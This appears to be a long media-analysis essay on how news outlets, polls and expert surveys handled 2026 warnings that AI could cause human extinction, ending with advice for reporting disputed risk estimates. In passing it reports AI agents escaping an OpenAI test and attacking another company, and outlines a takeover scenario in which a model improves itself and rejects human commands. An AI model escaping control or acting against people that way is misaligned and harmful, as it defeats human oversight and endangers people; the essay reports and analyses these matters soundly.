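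Trump replied in a series of posts on Monday, September 14. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to suspect the executives, but it could equally be a reason to think they were sincere.

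### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Leike had led a safety team and was better known than Coxon, so seniority does not explain the difference.

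X counts views, so one person who sees a post several times can add several to the total. Huamani, reporting for the AP, wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably much smaller, though still very large for a post about AI safety.

Lichtenberg thinks public opposition to data centers had made people receptive to the warning. Polls in February and March 2026 found a majority against data centers for the first time, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for or against what Coxon wrote.

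The break-in is another possible explanation. It happened between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, as did most of the growth in opposition to data centers. Comparing the two posts therefore can't show whether the break-in or the opposition mattered more, or whether Hubinger's reply mattered more than either.

Coxon also had help from the *Wall Street Journal*. He gave the newspaper an exclusive interview on the day he resigned, and its story came out alongside his posts. Its coverage was therefore part of the event from the start, rather than a report on what people were already sharing.

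### Five reports and two broadcasts

A few reports illustrate how journalists handled the warnings. Nobody sampled them at random or coded them systematically, so they can't show how common any feature of the coverage was. They include Huamani's AP story and Lichtenberg's analysis in *Fortune*. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) is a seven-minute television interview with Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains the odds that AI researchers quote, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is based on an interview with Coxon.

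| Report | Main voices | Basis of the 10 percent | Doubts about the warning | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani, September 9 | Coxon, through his posts | Figure not mentioned | None | New monitoring at the companies |
| PBS News Hour, September 9 | A *Wall Street Journal* reporter | Not asked | David Sacks, in paraphrase | Regulation, agreement with China |
| Axios, analysis, September 9 | AI researchers and executives | Called shorthand for great uncertainty | Suspicion of marketing, unattributed | Sanders's ban |
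| Axios, interview, September 9 | Coxon | Figure not mentioned | None | None |
| Lichtenberg, September 10 | AI researchers and politicians | Not discussed | None by experts, but warns about cascades | Bills and a treaty |

None of the five quoted an AI researcher who thought extinction very unlikely. The doubts they included were mostly about motive. Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accused companies such as Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to raise money and shape regulation. Readers could learn that some people distrusted the warning, but not whether any specialist had technical grounds for rejecting it.

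None of the five explained how Hubinger had arrived at his figure either. The Axios analysis came closest, noting that a 10 percent estimate inside a laboratory can reflect enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But it also set Hubinger's figure beside Amodei's 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Readers could mistake the two figures for a range of estimates of the same outcome. The analysis also drew a comparison with a Boeing safety chief who gives one-in-ten odds before takeoff. This conveys how alarming the number is but not how weak its basis is, because an engineer's failure rate for an aircraft comes from tests and past flights.

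Ramkumar clearly explained to PBS viewers the mechanism researchers fear. A model would learn to improve itself, then to reject human commands, and might eventually decide that it did not need people. He said researchers attached probabilities to such scenarios without necessarily calling them likely. Ramkumar, the programme's only guest, had interviewed Coxon for the *Journal* and was describing his own story. A second guest with technical knowledge could have questioned the steps in the scenario.

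Some details changed as the story spread. The anchor, Geoff Bennett, seemed to attribute the figure of roughly 10 percent to Coxon, although Ramkumar had just credited it to a top Anthropic scientist. Ramkumar said that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game". Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, but he told Axios that he still owned equity in OpenAI. Viewers might have wanted to know about that stake, although it gives little reason to doubt his sincerity, since it would probably lose value if governments restricted the company. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but was worried that it would have to. That sounds considerably milder than his post, in which he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly".

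Two television broadcasts the following week were more dramatic. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column that criticises other networks, quotes both. On September 14 Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's "Today" with "Doomsday warning!" and asked Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* how worried people should be. Tyrangiel answered "Extremely worried" and described the Hugging Face break-in. The next evening David Muir led ABC's "World News Tonight" with Trump's rejection of the warnings. Muir attributed the 10 percent estimate to "a former AI researcher". That description fits Coxon but not Hubinger, who still had his job. The mistake matters because a current head of alignment research has more authority on the subject, and more to lose, than someone who has just quit. The columnist chose these passages to show bias, so they are poor evidence of what was in the rest of the programmes.

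News coverage mentioned remedies but examined them little. PBS reported that Coxon and others wanted a global slowdown and that members of Congress could not agree on specific rules. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what they should do, but he did propose a remedy on Fox News. The Daily Wire, a conservative website, quotes his September 9 interview with Bret Baier, in which he said that countries had no choice but to cooperate. A call for cooperation is weak efficacy information unless someone also explains how inspectors would verify each country's compliance.

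### What the polls asked

Pollsters soon published new figures, and some headlines overstated them. On September 18, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a POLITICO poll. Two days earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had described what appears to be the same poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. People can judge a risk to be moderate without being terrified. The "now" in Landymore's headline also implies a change, which one poll can't show.

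CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on September 18, reported that most Americans worried AI models would "act on their own to harm people", but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. An Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21 asked how serious the risks of AI were. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly.

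Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reported the highest figure for fear of extinction. It found that 73 percent of Americans were very (38 percent) or somewhat (35 percent) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". By comparison, when YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

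Concern did not necessarily rise by 27 points between the two polls. It is much easier to worry about something that could threaten survival than about something that will end the human race, so the newer question would probably have produced a higher figure in 2023 as well. Both questions also measure concern, which depends on severity as well as probability. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance may still say they are very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, so neither question measures how many people accept Hubinger's estimate.

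YouGov (2023) repeated its April question on November 20, 2023, and 43 percent of 1,989 adults were concerned, a slightly smaller share than in April. Between the two surveys, the extinction statement had made front pages and Britain had held its summit on AI safety. Concern may already have been elevated in April, because news of the pause letter had spread only days before that survey. Still, months of prominent warnings did not produce a lasting rise.

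In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 percent thought it would do more good than harm, little changed from its March 30 poll. The break-in and Coxon's resignation both happened between those polls. People could easily have become more worried about extinction without expecting more harm from AI in their daily lives, but the result is a reason to doubt that the September news greatly changed opinion of AI in general.

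The Quinnipiac results also suggest that the most publicised danger, AI agents harming humanity on their own, was not people's greatest concern. Asked to choose, 33 percent were more concerned about that danger, while 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity.

### A partisan gap

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. The gap between the two groups grew from 3 points to 17.

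The series can't show that the September warnings caused that gap. Even if YouGov did every interview after Coxon resigned on September 8, the increase among liberals could have happened at any time in the previous three years. If it did the interviews earlier, they could not reflect the warnings. To estimate the warnings' effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in the first week of September and again later that month.

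Other evidence suggests that the partisan gap is older than Trump's posts. Earlier in 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The question did not mention AI, so it is only a rough guide. In the Economist/YouGov poll taken after the posts, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The gap between Democrats and Republicans looks wider in this poll, at 24 points rather than 9, but people may differ more about which risks are "very serious" than about whether they are concerned.

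Trump's posts were an unusually clear party cue. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump accused Democrats of stirring up the panic and grouped it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Supporters who had never thought about alignment could now connect it with disputes where they had already taken sides. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had meanwhile suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

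Until then, party cues had been more mixed. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, according to Lichtenberg. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict data centers. ABC's lead on September 15 presented the story as a conflict between the president and the AI companies. Trump's reply was news, but when a broadcast opens with it, viewers learn where their party stands before they hear what the researchers fear.

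The pattern so far differs from that on climate change, where Republicans grew more sceptical as prominent Democrats endorsed the science. On YouGov's question, conservatives' concern about AI held steady and liberals' rose. This may be because Trump had made the AI industry part of his record, so that distrust of him, the companies and the technology went together, but the polls do not test this directly.

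The parties were also closer on policy than on fear. AP-NORC found that majorities in both parties said AI was developing too fast. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. If Republicans made up 30 percent of adults, more than half of them would have supported the standards even if the other 14 percent of adults were all Republicans. Coverage that focused on whether the danger was a hoax could have hidden that agreement.

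### Objections from right and left

Conservative critics mostly thought the coverage was too alarmist. The Fox News column complained that the networks were giving viewers "Forecasts, not facts". That objection is partly fair to "Doomsday warning!", which stirred viewers' emotions before giving them any information. But coverage of an uncertain risk has to include forecasts. Molina and Rowland also had only a prediction from chemistry in 1974. "Today" did also report something that had already happened, the Hugging Face break-in.

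The Daily Wire complained that the media had turned a "random guy" into a good Samaritan. Coxon was indeed little known, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. His opinion on the odds of extinction would deserve less weight than that of someone who had studied the problem for years. He was a better source on what his colleagues said in private, and several of them publicly confirmed his account. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) criticized Amodei, whom its editors called the most annoying chief executive in the country, though that has little bearing on whether he was right.

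The objection from the left was that the people causing the danger were also deciding what to do about it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI riskier, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argued against letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf was criticizing Amodei's power rather than the press, but the same point applies to reporters, who took the warning, the probability and the proposed remedy largely from employees and executives of AI companies. Much of their earlier AI news had also come from industry.

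The computer scientist Cal Newport was more impressed by the replies from current staff than by Coxon. He recalled a former OpenAI engineer who in 2023 had been certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That prediction failed, and readers can't judge insiders' forecasts without knowing how earlier ones turned out. Its failure doesn't refute the newer warnings, because by 2026 the companies were describing AI's actual part in building its successors. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a column about the press, Linehan (2026) found that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

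Journalists who featured the warnings prominently replied that the warnings were news because of the speakers' positions. The Axios newsletter that reprinted the posts called them "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that members of Congress needed to know what the people building AI believed. It said ignoring those people would be reckless because they had seen models the public had not.

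This is a good defence of running the story. More senior people had given similar warnings before, but it was unusual for a company's head of alignment research to endorse a colleague who had just accused their employer of gambling with human lives. The suspicion that Anthropic was advertising itself weeks before a share sale doesn't fit well with Coxon's forfeited equity, and many readers would hesitate to invest in a company whose staff expect it to lose control of its product. But the defence doesn't excuse reporters for the questions they didn't ask. If a source matters because of inside knowledge, an interviewer should ask which part of the estimate depends on that knowledge.

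### Policy up to December

Sanders had scheduled a senators' briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for the week after Coxon's post. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. *Fortune*'s analysis presents the political response as immediate and bipartisan, and counts Sanders's work on legislation as part of it. Cruz's remark fits that description, but Sanders had announced the bill before Coxon resigned.

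Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the AI issues that candidates of both parties campaigned on were job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The news outlet Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The election changed what Congress could do about AI, but it is poor evidence that people voted out of fear of extinction.

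California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A court can examine that allegation much more easily than Hubinger's estimate, because the allegation concerns a past event, a known victim and precautions that OpenAI did or did not take.

On November 30 Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposed for legislation, which include risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by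 a median of two to three days. A headline about a company pausing for safety could therefore be accurate and still lead readers to overestimate the effect.

### What the coverage added to the incidents

The break-in explains several of these developments better than the September coverage does. The employees' petition, Casar's letters and the Sanders bill all came before Coxon resigned. California's lawsuit is about the break-in, and Amodei cites it in his first essay as one of two things that changed his mind. Even if Coxon had left quietly, all of these except perhaps the essay would probably have happened.

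But most politicians presumably learned of the break-in from news reports of the companies' announcements, or from aides who had read them. When Sanders announced the bill, he said there was a frightening new story about AI "nearly every day". The summer's coverage may have influenced him without first changing public opinion, but only his office's emails and memos could show how much.

The September coverage contributed most visibly to the public debate. It brought an estimate that had circulated among specialists for years to people who had never heard of it, and it put pressure on politicians to take a position. Trump had long opposed AI regulation, but he had not made the extinction warnings a personal cause in this way. He was responding to Amodei and other executives as well as to the general alarm, so the coverage alone does not explain his response. If Republican voters come to see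 concern about AI as disloyal, the publicity will have made it harder to win Republican support for a law, even though it also made the subject harder for both parties to ignore.

Researchers could test part of this by counting how often members of Congress mentioned AI escaping human control in the weeks after the July disclosures and again after September 8. The September surge began with a resignation, not a new attack, so a jump in mentions would be some evidence that publicity had an effect apart from the incidents themselves. It would not be conclusive, because OpenAI had released a powerful new model on September 3 and its leaders had issued their own warnings in the days before Coxon's post. The election was also eight weeks away, and politicians were looking for subjects that worried voters.

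## How to report a disputed AI warning

In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include climate change deniers to be impartial, just as they would not need someone to deny that Manchester United had won 2–0 last Saturday. Reporters can treat the cause of global warming as settled because they have a temperature record and the agreement of about 97 percent of climate scientists. But nobody has a measurement that could settle whether AI will cause human extinction, and specialists put the chance anywhere from almost zero to near certainty.

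A reporter who leaves out either the people who expect a catastrophe or those who dismiss one is taking a side without enough evidence. But quoting one of each can also mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun. A story that quoted only those two would make the field look split into two extreme camps, although most researchers who answer surveys give figures in between.

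### What surveys of researchers found

One widely cited figure, a 5 percent chance of extinction, comes from an October 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 percent of those they contacted. Respondents imagined AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 percent among its possible long-run effects. The median, or middle, answer for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent.

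Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions. The first was about the probability that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent. The second was about the probability of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the answers should have been lower, but the median was 10 percent.

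The two groups differed less than those medians suggest. Forty-seven percent of people answered 10 percent or more to the first question, and 51 percent did so to the second. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5 to 10. Chance could account for much of the difference, since different people answered each question.

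AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group that ran the survey, says that every respondent who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that all four wordings produced similar results. This is good evidence that many AI researchers do not consider the risk negligible, but poor evidence for any claim that depends on the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower figures.

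Some researchers rejected the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because of the survey's framing. Open Philanthropy, which also funded the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement, helped pay for the survey. The survey team paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand to avoid attracting mainly people who were worried about AI. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI.

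The survey's age is now a bigger problem. Its respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Three years later, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cited a collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had just released and a *Le Monde* headline quoting someone's complaint that the company had "annihilated my field of research". The error in the respondents' mathematics forecast doesn't show whether their extinction estimates were too high or too low. But many of them have probably changed their minds since, so a reporter should give the survey's date along with the 5 percent figure.

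In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, without using probabilities. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, of whom 7.6 percent started the survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3 percent named existential risk, while 4 percent named alignment and control, 8.8 percent misinformation and 10.6 percent malicious use.

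The headline of the team's own article, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, goes too far in adding that the survey "suggests not". Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction may still worry most about losing a job next year. The survey measured which danger came first in people's minds, so it doesn't contradict the survey by Grace and colleagues.

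The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates. It reports a survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public, conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026, about the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 5 percent and 10 percent if progress is rapid.

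Putting that last 10 percent next to the "more than 10 percent" that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September could mislead readers, because Hubinger meant the death of everyone within a decade. Extinction would also count as a catastrophe in the institute's survey, unless it happened very slowly, so a consistent expert would not rate it as more likely than catastrophe. The median estimate for extinction by 2050 would therefore have been about 5 percent at most, even with rapid progress. Hubinger is much more worried than the typical expert on that panel was, although the panel answered before the Hugging Face break-in.

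"Catastrophe" can also mean something far milder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming practical safety measures, they gave five of these risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, a more than 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a cyberattack that caused large enough losses would count even if it killed nobody.

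| Survey | Date of answers | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, first direct question | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Existential risk as greatest worry | None | Named by 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% |
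| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 10% |

Even forecasting specialists can get the wording wrong. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its earlier post about the same panel, after readers noticed an error involving a question that asked forecasters to predict other people's judgements. Reporters can guard against such errors by printing the question, or at least the outcome and the deadline.

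Researchers may agree more about what to do than about the odds. In 2023, 70 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues asked wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so the apparent increase in support for slowing AI is only suggestive. A reporter who covers only the dispute over probabilities could miss substantial agreement on policy.

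### Mean and median

The answers to a single question average 5 or 16.2 percent, depending on whether one uses the median or the mean. If five experts put the chance of extinction at 1, 1, 2, 6 and 90 percent, for example, the median is 2 percent and the mean is 20 percent.

A headline saying that experts see a 20 percent chance of extinction would match none of the five experts' estimates. Four of them gave 6 percent or less, and without the fifth, the mean would fall to 2.5 percent. But a headline giving the median, 2 percent, would completely hide the fifth expert's estimate. If the fourth expert moved from 6 to 86 percent, the mean would rise to 36 percent while the median stayed at 2, even though two of the five would now think extinction very likely.

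Which average is better depends on how likely each expert is to be correct. Someone who thinks they are all equally likely to be correct should use the mean, and 18 of its 20 percentage points come from the expert who said 90. Someone who has found a mistake in that expert's reasoning should ignore the 90. A reporter who can't judge the reasoning can list all five numbers. For a large survey, the reporter could give the median and the share of respondents who gave 10 percent or more.

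### Opinions, measurements and kinds of expertise

A poll of climate scientists summarises evidence that other people can check, such as temperature records from thermometers and satellites. Researchers asked about extinction from AI have no comparable record to summarise. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds. Human-IST Institute's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. The review found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe might begin. The reviewers want more attention paid to how society uses AI now, so they are not neutral, but their criticism of the calculations doesn't depend on that preference.

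Surveying more people helps because individual errors tend to cancel out, but it does not remove errors they share. If a thousand researchers formed their views from the same few influential essays, their average mostly reflects those essays. The Associated Press's checks on the hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island were also vulnerable to shared errors.

Reporters can find measurements of some parts of the problem. Evaluators test how well AI systems hack computers, how long they can work without help and whether they hide what they are doing. A measured trend in one of these abilities is better evidence than an opinion about it, because another laboratory can repeat the test. Such a trend still doesn't give the probability of extinction, which also depends on how people use the systems and respond to early failures.

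People called "AI experts" know very different things. Hubinger's work gives him detailed knowledge of whether researchers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. But we also need virologists and engineers to judge whether a hostile system could kill everyone, and political scientists to judge whether governments would act in time. An alignment researcher may know little more about those subjects than a well-read outsider. The review of 81 papers found that computer scientists and some analytical philosophers dominated the discussion.

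Even AI researchers' views differ according to where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may have known more because they could see unreleased models, but they may also have absorbed their employers' expectations.

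*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to learn them. The public event at Harvard is an extreme example of such self-selection. Before it began, the median audience member put the risk at about 50 percent, ten times the figure from the 2023 survey, although the audience answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

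In a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues, "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. AI experts gave 3 percent. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be checked within a few years, which is little evidence of skill over a century. Their risk estimates also aren't always lower than those of AI experts. In the institute's 2026 survey, they gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage, compared with 62 percent for AI experts and 35 percent for the public.

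### How readers react to uncertainty

Admitting uncertainty may reduce readers' trust in a story less than editors might fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues published five experiments on this, with 5,780 participants in total. Some people saw a plain figure on a subject such as migration or global warming, while others saw the same figure with a numerical range or with words explaining that it could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. One experiment used a real article about the labour market on the BBC News website, and a numerical range again did little to reduce readers' trust.

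Statisticians can calculate a margin of error for unemployment because they know how many people they interviewed and how they chose them. The range from 0.01 to 99.9 percent for AI doom comes from people who disagree. If a reporter printed it like a margin of error, readers might mistake the disagreement for an imprecise measurement, but nobody has measured the danger.

Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice's 2020 review of research on uncertainty in science communication found that technical uncertainty, such as an error range or a probability, usually had no effect on audiences or a positive one. Disagreement among experts was the kind of uncertainty most likely to have negative effects, including lower trust or belief. An honest story about extinction from AI has to include that disagreement. A resulting drop in trust isn't necessarily a failure of communication, because readers should have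 less confidence in any one specialist when specialists disagree this much.

Experiments are less helpful for deciding how to describe the disagreement. Patrice Kohl and her colleagues tested weight-of-evidence statements in 2016, but for claims on which most experts were on one side. With AI, a statement about the spread of opinion should leave readers uncertain but accurately informed about who thinks what. Koehler's experiments are somewhat reassuring, because paired comments did little harm when economists really were divided, but most news stories don't include the full tally that his participants saw.

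### Reporting "more than 10 percent"

The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) attributes the September estimate to the right kind of person but leaves out the ten-year limit. A careful report that week might have continued like this:

> The estimate is the personal judgement of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and it covers the next ten years. He considers the risk from existing models low. Nobody can calculate the odds from past cases because there are none, and his post did not explain how AI would kill everyone. Some specialists consider extinction almost impossible and others expect it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in May and June, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming rapid progress. Anthropic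 sells AI and is preparing to sell shares, though Hubinger's warning could also lead to rules that cost it money. In July, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. Nobody was hurt, and the attack did not show that AI could kill people on a large scale. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of AI research. They say the necessary tools do not exist yet. The Trump administration argues that the United States cannot pause because China would not.

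The sentence about Hubinger's interests is the weakest, because it suggests a motive without evidence that he has one. A reporter should ask him whether he owns shares in Anthropic and print the answer. The reporter could also ask which part of his estimate rests on models the public hasn't seen, and what result would make him halve it.

The passage summarises other estimates instead of listing the most dramatic ones, because those often describe different things but would look like answers to the same question in a list. Klainerman notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite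 safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high".

Descriptions of remedies also need care. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It doesn't ask companies to slow down now, so a headline saying that 1,171 workers demanded a pause would be wrong. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the administration's objection to an American pause. That objection has much less force against an agreement that includes China, if inspectors could verify it. This distinction is the story's efficacy information, and without it readers may conclude that nothing can be done.

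### Existing guidance and two objections

The Associated Press added an AI chapter to its stylebook in 2023. The chapter warns reporters against repeating developers' claims about their own tools without checking them and against focusing only on the distant future. In 2022, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a list of 18 common pitfalls in AI coverage, based on more than 50 news articles. The pitfalls include making misleading comparisons with human intelligence and uncritically quoting people with a stake in the product.

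Both respond to a real weakness, since, as Nielsen says, coverage of AI has often taken the industry's claims at face value. But they deal mainly with companies that oversell their products. A reporter can check a claim that software detects cancer by asking for the test results, but nobody can check a ten-year forecast of extinction that way. Treating the forecast as hype would mean assuming it is false. The advice about far-off futures is also hard to apply to a researcher who says the danger could arrive within a decade.

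The passage above could bury an urgent warning, because it takes more than 200 words to qualify a claim of about a dozen, and many people read only the headline. A radio bulletin could use two sentences: "A senior safety researcher at Anthropic says there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. That is his own judgement, and other specialists' estimates range from almost zero to near certainty." This version puts the warning first and still makes clear that it is a disputed personal estimate.

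Qualifications don't always weaken a warning. The Associated Press's carefully qualified bubble story still alarmed reporters in Harrisburg. But adding a qualification is not always enough to warn readers. Adding "for now" to the flu comparison in early 2020 did little to prepare them for March. It matters more whether the story explains how bad things could become and how soon.

Reporting a low probability without the stakes can make a warning seem unimportant. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people equals an expected 80 million deaths, so a reporter who writes that the risk is "only" 1 percent is misleading readers about its importance. The 80 million figure is no more reliable than the guess behind it. But people who disagree about whether the chance is 1 or 10 percent could both support strong precautions, because the expected death toll is high either way. Their disagreement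 matters most when the precautions are expensive.

The other objection is that weighing experts gives reporters the power to shut out a minority that is right. A reporter who had counted how many experts held each view in February 2020 would have given Messonnier's warning about the coronavirus very little space. AI researchers also have no obvious majority view. Those who think extinction is more likely than not are a minority, and so are those who put the chance near zero. Reporters can change which view looks eccentric by choosing whom to count, for example company employees, university computer scientists or superforecasters.

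Saying who was counted and why limits this power but doesn't remove it. Reporters can also give a minority view space in proportion to how well its reasons stand up to questions. That requires an editor or reporter who can follow a technical argument, and many newsrooms have cut those jobs.

Newsrooms without such a person could at least keep a dated list of forecasts made by the people they quote. Forecasts about extinction can't be checked in time to be useful, but many of the same people also make predictions about the next year or two. Amodei, for example, feared that AI agents could take over the internet within 12 months. By September 2027, reporters can ask him whether any system has come close and mention his answer the next time they quote his odds.
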